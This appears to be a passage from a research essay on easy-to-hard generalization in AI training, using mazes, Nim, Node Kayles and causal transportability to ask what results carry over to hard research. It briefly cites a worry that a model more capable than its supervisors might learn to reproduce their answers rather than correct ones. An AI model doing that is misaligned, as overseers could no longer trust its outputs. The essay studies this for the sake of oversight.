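A defender can reply that the procedure includes looking for new representations, as it did for Kaplan and Simon, and that even easy research needs a little of this, though hard research needs far more. That is plausible, but the experiments would then have to show that training on easy cases strengthens the search for ideas. The success of the maze networks is no evidence of this, because they applied a learned step inside a fixed kind of maze and never had to find a new way to describe one.

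The argument therefore uses "procedure" in two senses. If the word means a familiar series of steps, the maze results support the claim that models learn procedures they can extend, but many hard research tasks need something else. If it also covers the search for ideas, the claim about research becomes believable, but the maze results no longer support the claim about models. This is the argument's most serious weakness, and fixing it would require evidence of easy-to-hard generalization on tasks where even the easy cases require the model to find a missing idea.

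### Labels that fit more than one rule

In chess and formal proof, the same standard of correctness applies to easy and hard problems. Checkmate, for example, is defined the same way whether it is two moves away or fifty. Some evidence suggests that models can learn such a standard from easy cases. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports that, in work by Sun, Yu and colleagues, models trained on easy problems to score answers could do well on harder ones, while models trained to write answers did not necessarily do so.

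However, the labels themselves may not determine the standard. Suppose a model sees every Nim position with at most two heaps, each correctly labelled as a win or a loss for the player to move. With two heaps, that player loses exactly when they are equal. At least two rules fit all of these labels:

- The player to move loses when the exclusive-or of the heap sizes is zero.
- The player to move loses when every heap size occurs an even number of times.

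With Nim heaps of 1, 2 and 3, the exclusive-or is zero, so the player to move loses. The rule that the player to move loses only when every heap size occurs an even number of times wrongly predicts a win, because each size occurs once. The two methods agree on every two-heap position, so more examples of that kind would never distinguish them. The rules of Nim determine which prediction is correct, but a model that learns only from the labels may not use those rules.

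In policy, there may be no rules to settle which goal past decisions reflect. If the best plan in each of a city's easy decisions both shortened drives and brought people closer to a doctor, the record of those decisions fits either goal. But when the city must choose between a wider bridge and a clinic, the right choice depends on the goal. Human ratings can be ambiguous in a similar way. When raters judge a case correctly, their answer is the same as the right answer, so Burns and colleagues warn that a model more capable than its supervisors might learn to predict the supervisors' answers rather than the right ones.

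The best reply is that trained models don't choose at random among the rules that fit. Burns and colleagues hope that a strong model already represents the intended task clearly, so the labels only need to show which task is meant. This is reasonable for checkmate or a valid proof, which are common in the text models learn from, but less so for a standard that nobody has written down. A few labels on well-chosen hard cases would also help. One correct label for 1, 2 and 3 rules out the even-number rule, but choosing that case requires someone who has thought of both rules and knows the answer.

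### Rats, mice and the extrapolator's circle

The argument is missing the step from one setting to another, which is the subject of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to carry a result over unless there is a specific reason not to. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that the less researchers know about two settings, the safer this inference looks, because they can name fewer differences between them.

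Steel asks for evidence that the same mechanism operates in both settings. This creates a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a substitute because they can't study the target well enough to learn its full mechanism, but without that knowledge they can't tell whether the substitute is a good one.

His solution is to compare only the stages where an important difference is likely. Aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats, but studies had found no such effect in mice. To learn which animal was the better guide to people, researchers compared how each species processes the poison. An early stage was similar in all three. At a later stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path to cancer in people or deliberately exposing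 anyone.

A similar comparison is possible for AI training. A long calculation probably resembles a large maze, because the model can repeat a step it already knows. A task that needs a new idea probably differs because the solver has to propose a step whose prior probability may be close to zero. Researchers could study this step by itself, using problems that people solved after a model's training data ended, and measure how often the model proposes the crucial idea before and after training on easy tasks. If the rate doesn't change, good results on mazes are a poor reason to expect progress on problems that need a new idea.

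*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) doubts that Steel's method works as well for predictions. People exposed to aflatoxins already had high rates of liver cancer, so the question was whether the poison had caused it. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something that nobody has tried in the target population. The features that matter, such as how people will respond, may show up only after the policy has begun. Overseers have this harder problem, because they want to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has solved. A test on recently solved problems is useful only to the extent that the ideas still missing resemble those found recently.

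### Which differences block transfer

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list threats to a result but rarely state the assumptions under which it would carry over. They write that listing threats looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption explicitly attracts criticism. They developed a formal method for stating such assumptions and working out what follows from them.

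In their basic example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*), summed over every age *z*.

Here do(*x*) means that the experimenters assigned the treatment, *y* is the outcome, and the star marks New York. The formula weights the effect at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

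The same formula works for kinds of task. Suppose, with invented figures, that training on easy problems raises success by 30 percentage points on longer versions of those problems and by 2 points on problems that need a new idea. If 90% of the test problems are of the longer kind, the average gain is 27.2 points. If only 40% of an overseer's tasks are of that kind, the expected gain is 13.2 points. But a study that uses only mazes can't measure the gain on problems that need a new idea, so the formula has no value for the other 60% of the overseer's tasks.

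Weighting can also go wrong when researchers measure a proxy for the variable that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a study that records people's language skills instead of their age. If New Yorkers acquire those skills earlier, people with the same score in the two cities may differ in age and respond differently. Difficulty ratings can mislead in the same way. If models solve a chess puzzle and a research question each 10% of the time, the two may still be hard for different reasons, so the matching rate doesn't justify applying a result from one to the other.

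To keep track of such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what affects what and mark every place where the two settings may differ. According to *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), the task is to decide whether what the settings share outweighs the marked differences. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes a formal test for this as both sufficient and necessary for causal effects. If the test fails, no formula can give the right answer in every case that fits the diagram.

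Khosrowi's three levels of difference help to apply this to depth and novelty:

| Difference between settings | Example from schools | Example from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| How common something is | Small classes help more with good teachers, and one region has more of them | One set of tasks has more long problems |
| How strongly it acts | Extra lessons help in one region but embarrass pupils in another | Extra repetitions help more in mazes than in chess |
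| Whether the causal path exists | A policy has no route to the outcome | The step a task needs isn't one the model can propose |

Greater depth is often the first kind of difference, and researchers can correct for it if their study covered a wide enough range of depths. The need for a new idea is more likely to remove part of the causal path. In that case researchers can't use the maze results in the calculation and would have to measure the effect of training on the tasks themselves.

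The diagrams don't solve the problem of the extrapolator's circle, because they record what researchers already believe about the two settings. Researchers who don't know whether an open problem requires a new idea can't tell where to put the mark.

### When failure counts for more than success

People sometimes say that failure in a clean game is stronger evidence against a training method than success is in its favour. A game has exact labels and fixed rules, so a method that fails there seems unlikely to work in the real world.

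Whether this is right depends on two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a method passes the game if it would also work on the real task, and *q* the chance that it passes if it wouldn't. A pass multiplies the odds that the method works by *p*/*q*, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). When *p* is larger than *q*, failure shifts the odds by a larger factor than success exactly when

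*p* + *q* > 1.

So the claim holds for tests that methods tend to pass. Here are two invented cases, each starting from a 50% chance that the method works on the real task:

| | *p* | *q* | Chance it works, after a pass | Chance it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy game | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| A game with its own obstacle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% | 47% |

Nim with many heaps looks like the second case. It is a clean test, but it contains an obstacle, parity, that chess mostly lacks. AlphaZero-style programs play chess and Go better than any person, but Zhou and Riis report that theirs could handle fewer than 10 heaps of Nim, though one might have expected more than 50. A developer who had first tried the method on large Nim boards might have abandoned one of the most successful approaches in games.

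Failure is therefore strong evidence only if the obstacle in the game also exists in the real task. A method that can't extend a simple step to larger mazes is a poor candidate for long research projects, which need many reliable steps, but one that can't learn the exclusive-or from self-play may still do well in a field where partly correct ideas give partly correct results. The cause of the failure also matters, since a small or old model may lack a basic skill.

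### A model's skill and a conclusion about its training

Results can transfer in two ways. A model trained on chess might get better at mathematics, which would be a transfer of skill. Or researchers might learn from chess that a training method works, then use it to train a different model on mathematics. Overseers mostly need the second kind of transfer, so a maze-solving network's inability to plan a city is no evidence against training planners on easy plans.

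The study of planning problems in plain language, graphs and code has results of both kinds. Its researchers also trained models on mathematics and physics, and compared training on symbols followed by plain language with training on plain language alone:

| Trained on | Tested on | Symbols, then plain language | Plain language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning | 78.2% | 69.8% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 43.5% | 38.5% |
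| Physics | Physics | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| Mathematics | Physics | 23.0% | 13.5% |
| Physics | Mathematics | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The rows where the training and test subjects match show whether the method's advantage carries over. The method helped in planning and mathematics but not in physics. The last two rows concern skill. Symbols made mathematics training more useful for physics, but made little difference to how useful physics training was for mathematics.

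Burns and colleagues found even less consistency in weak-to-strong training. On a representative language task, the best method was to reinforce the strong model's own confident answers. On chess puzzles, training a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, worked best. For judging chatbot replies, the best method was extra training on the relevant text without labels. Someone who had run only the chess experiment would have recommended the wrong method for the other two tasks.

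For ordinary language tasks, encouraging confidence recovered about 80% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels. When the researchers added the weak model's answer to every question, which made copying it trivial, the figure fell to about 5%. They ran this test because they worried that future models will be very good at predicting what people would say. It is a good example of studying external validity because they identified a likely difference between the experiment and the real problem, then created it.

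### A crossed experiment

To separate depth from novelty, an experiment should vary both. It needs shallow and deep problems, and at each depth, one group of models should receive the key concept and another should not.

Ordinary Nim is a poor choice, because a solver given the exclusive-or rule would no longer need to search deeply. The experiment needs a game in which the concept replaces only part of the search.

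Many games related to Nim would also work. These are impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, and the player who moves last wins. As Zhou and Riis explain, the Sprague–Grundy theorem makes every position in such a game equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's value, which is the smallest non-negative integer that isn't the value of any position one move away. When a board has several separate parts, its value is the exclusive-or of the parts' values.

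In Node Kayles, for example, players take turns choosing a point in a network, which removes that point and every point joined to it. An empty board is worth 0. A single point is worth 1, because the only move from it leads to 0. From a row of three points, a player can take the middle and leave nothing, worth 0, or take an end and leave one point, worth 1, so the row is worth 2. By the same method, a row of five is worth 3. A position with rows of one, three and five points therefore behaves like Nim with heaps of 1, 2 and 3, and the player to move loses.

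Now suppose a board has eight separate networks. Without the concept, a solver has to search combinations of positions across all of them. With it, the solver can search each network separately and combine the results:

| | Concept supplied | Concept withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow: 20 positions in each network | 160 positions | 25.6 billion positions |
| Deep: 1,000 positions in each network | 8,000 positions | 10²⁴ positions |

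Search depth still matters once the concept is available, because the solver has to search inside each network. Node Kayles is PSPACE-complete, so a shortcut that removes this work in general is unlikely. The experimenters should use irregular networks, though, because the values of simple rows eventually repeat.

All the models would train on boards with one or two small networks, along with the winning moves for each board. During both training and testing, one group would also receive the rule for values and how to combine them. The other would receive a true but useless explanation of the same length, so that the groups differ only in whether they receive the concept. The game should have a new name and description, because Node Kayles may appear in a language model's training data.

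Proofs would provide an independent test. The pigeonhole principle is convenient because Cook's definitions greatly shorten its proofs and the number of pigeons sets the search depth. This test would suit a small model trained from scratch. For a language model that has already seen Cook's definitions, researchers could take a less familiar theorem in Lean, delete a definition from the library along with every result that uses it, and check that a short proof exists with the definition restored.

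### Matching the problems

If the models fail more often on problems without the concept, those problems may be harder. The fairest comparison is between deep problems with the concept and shallow problems without it, chosen so that untrained models solve both equally often. If untrained models solve 2% of the shallow problems, the experimenters can make the deep ones deeper until untrained models solve 2% of those too. Item response theory ratings based on many models would make the match more reliable.

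Sun and colleagues took a related precaution in OMEGA by choosing training problems of which the original model solved less than half, which left it room to improve. But each of their tests of new strategies has only 20 to 50 problems, so the standard error at a success rate of 10% is between 4 and 7 percentage points. With 400 problems, it would be 1.5 points.

If researchers choose problems by their success rates in one batch of attempts, some of the rates will have matched by luck, so researchers should measure the starting rates again with new attempts. Models should also have to win a whole game against a perfect opponent, because a single winning move could be a guess.

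### What each result would mean

The main question is how much training on shallow boards raises success on each of the two matched sets:

| Deep, with the concept | Shallow, without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | Little or no gain | Learning to go deeper doesn't supply missing ideas |
| Large gain | Similar gain | The argument for transfer is much stronger |
| Little or no gain | Little or no gain | The model didn't learn to go deeper, so the test can't tell us about ideas |
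| Little or no gain | Large gain | The model may have found a shortcut, or the concept may have leaked into training |

If the model fails without the concept, the researchers should supply it and test the same model again, as with a hint for the de Moivre equation. If the model succeeds, they should try it on another impartial game with different moves. It should need little new training if it has found the general rule for combining parts, but it will have to learn the new game from scratch if it has learned a pattern specific to Node Kayles.

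Another group of models should train on many small problems, each with a different definition removed, and then face larger problems that need yet another missing definition. This would test whether the training method helps models find new concepts, which the maze experiments never tested. If these models improve and the ones trained only on shallow boards don't, easy-to-hard training can help with finding new concepts, but only when the easy tasks also require it. If neither group improves, but both succeed when given the concept, that would be good evidence against the argument for transfer, at least for models of that size.
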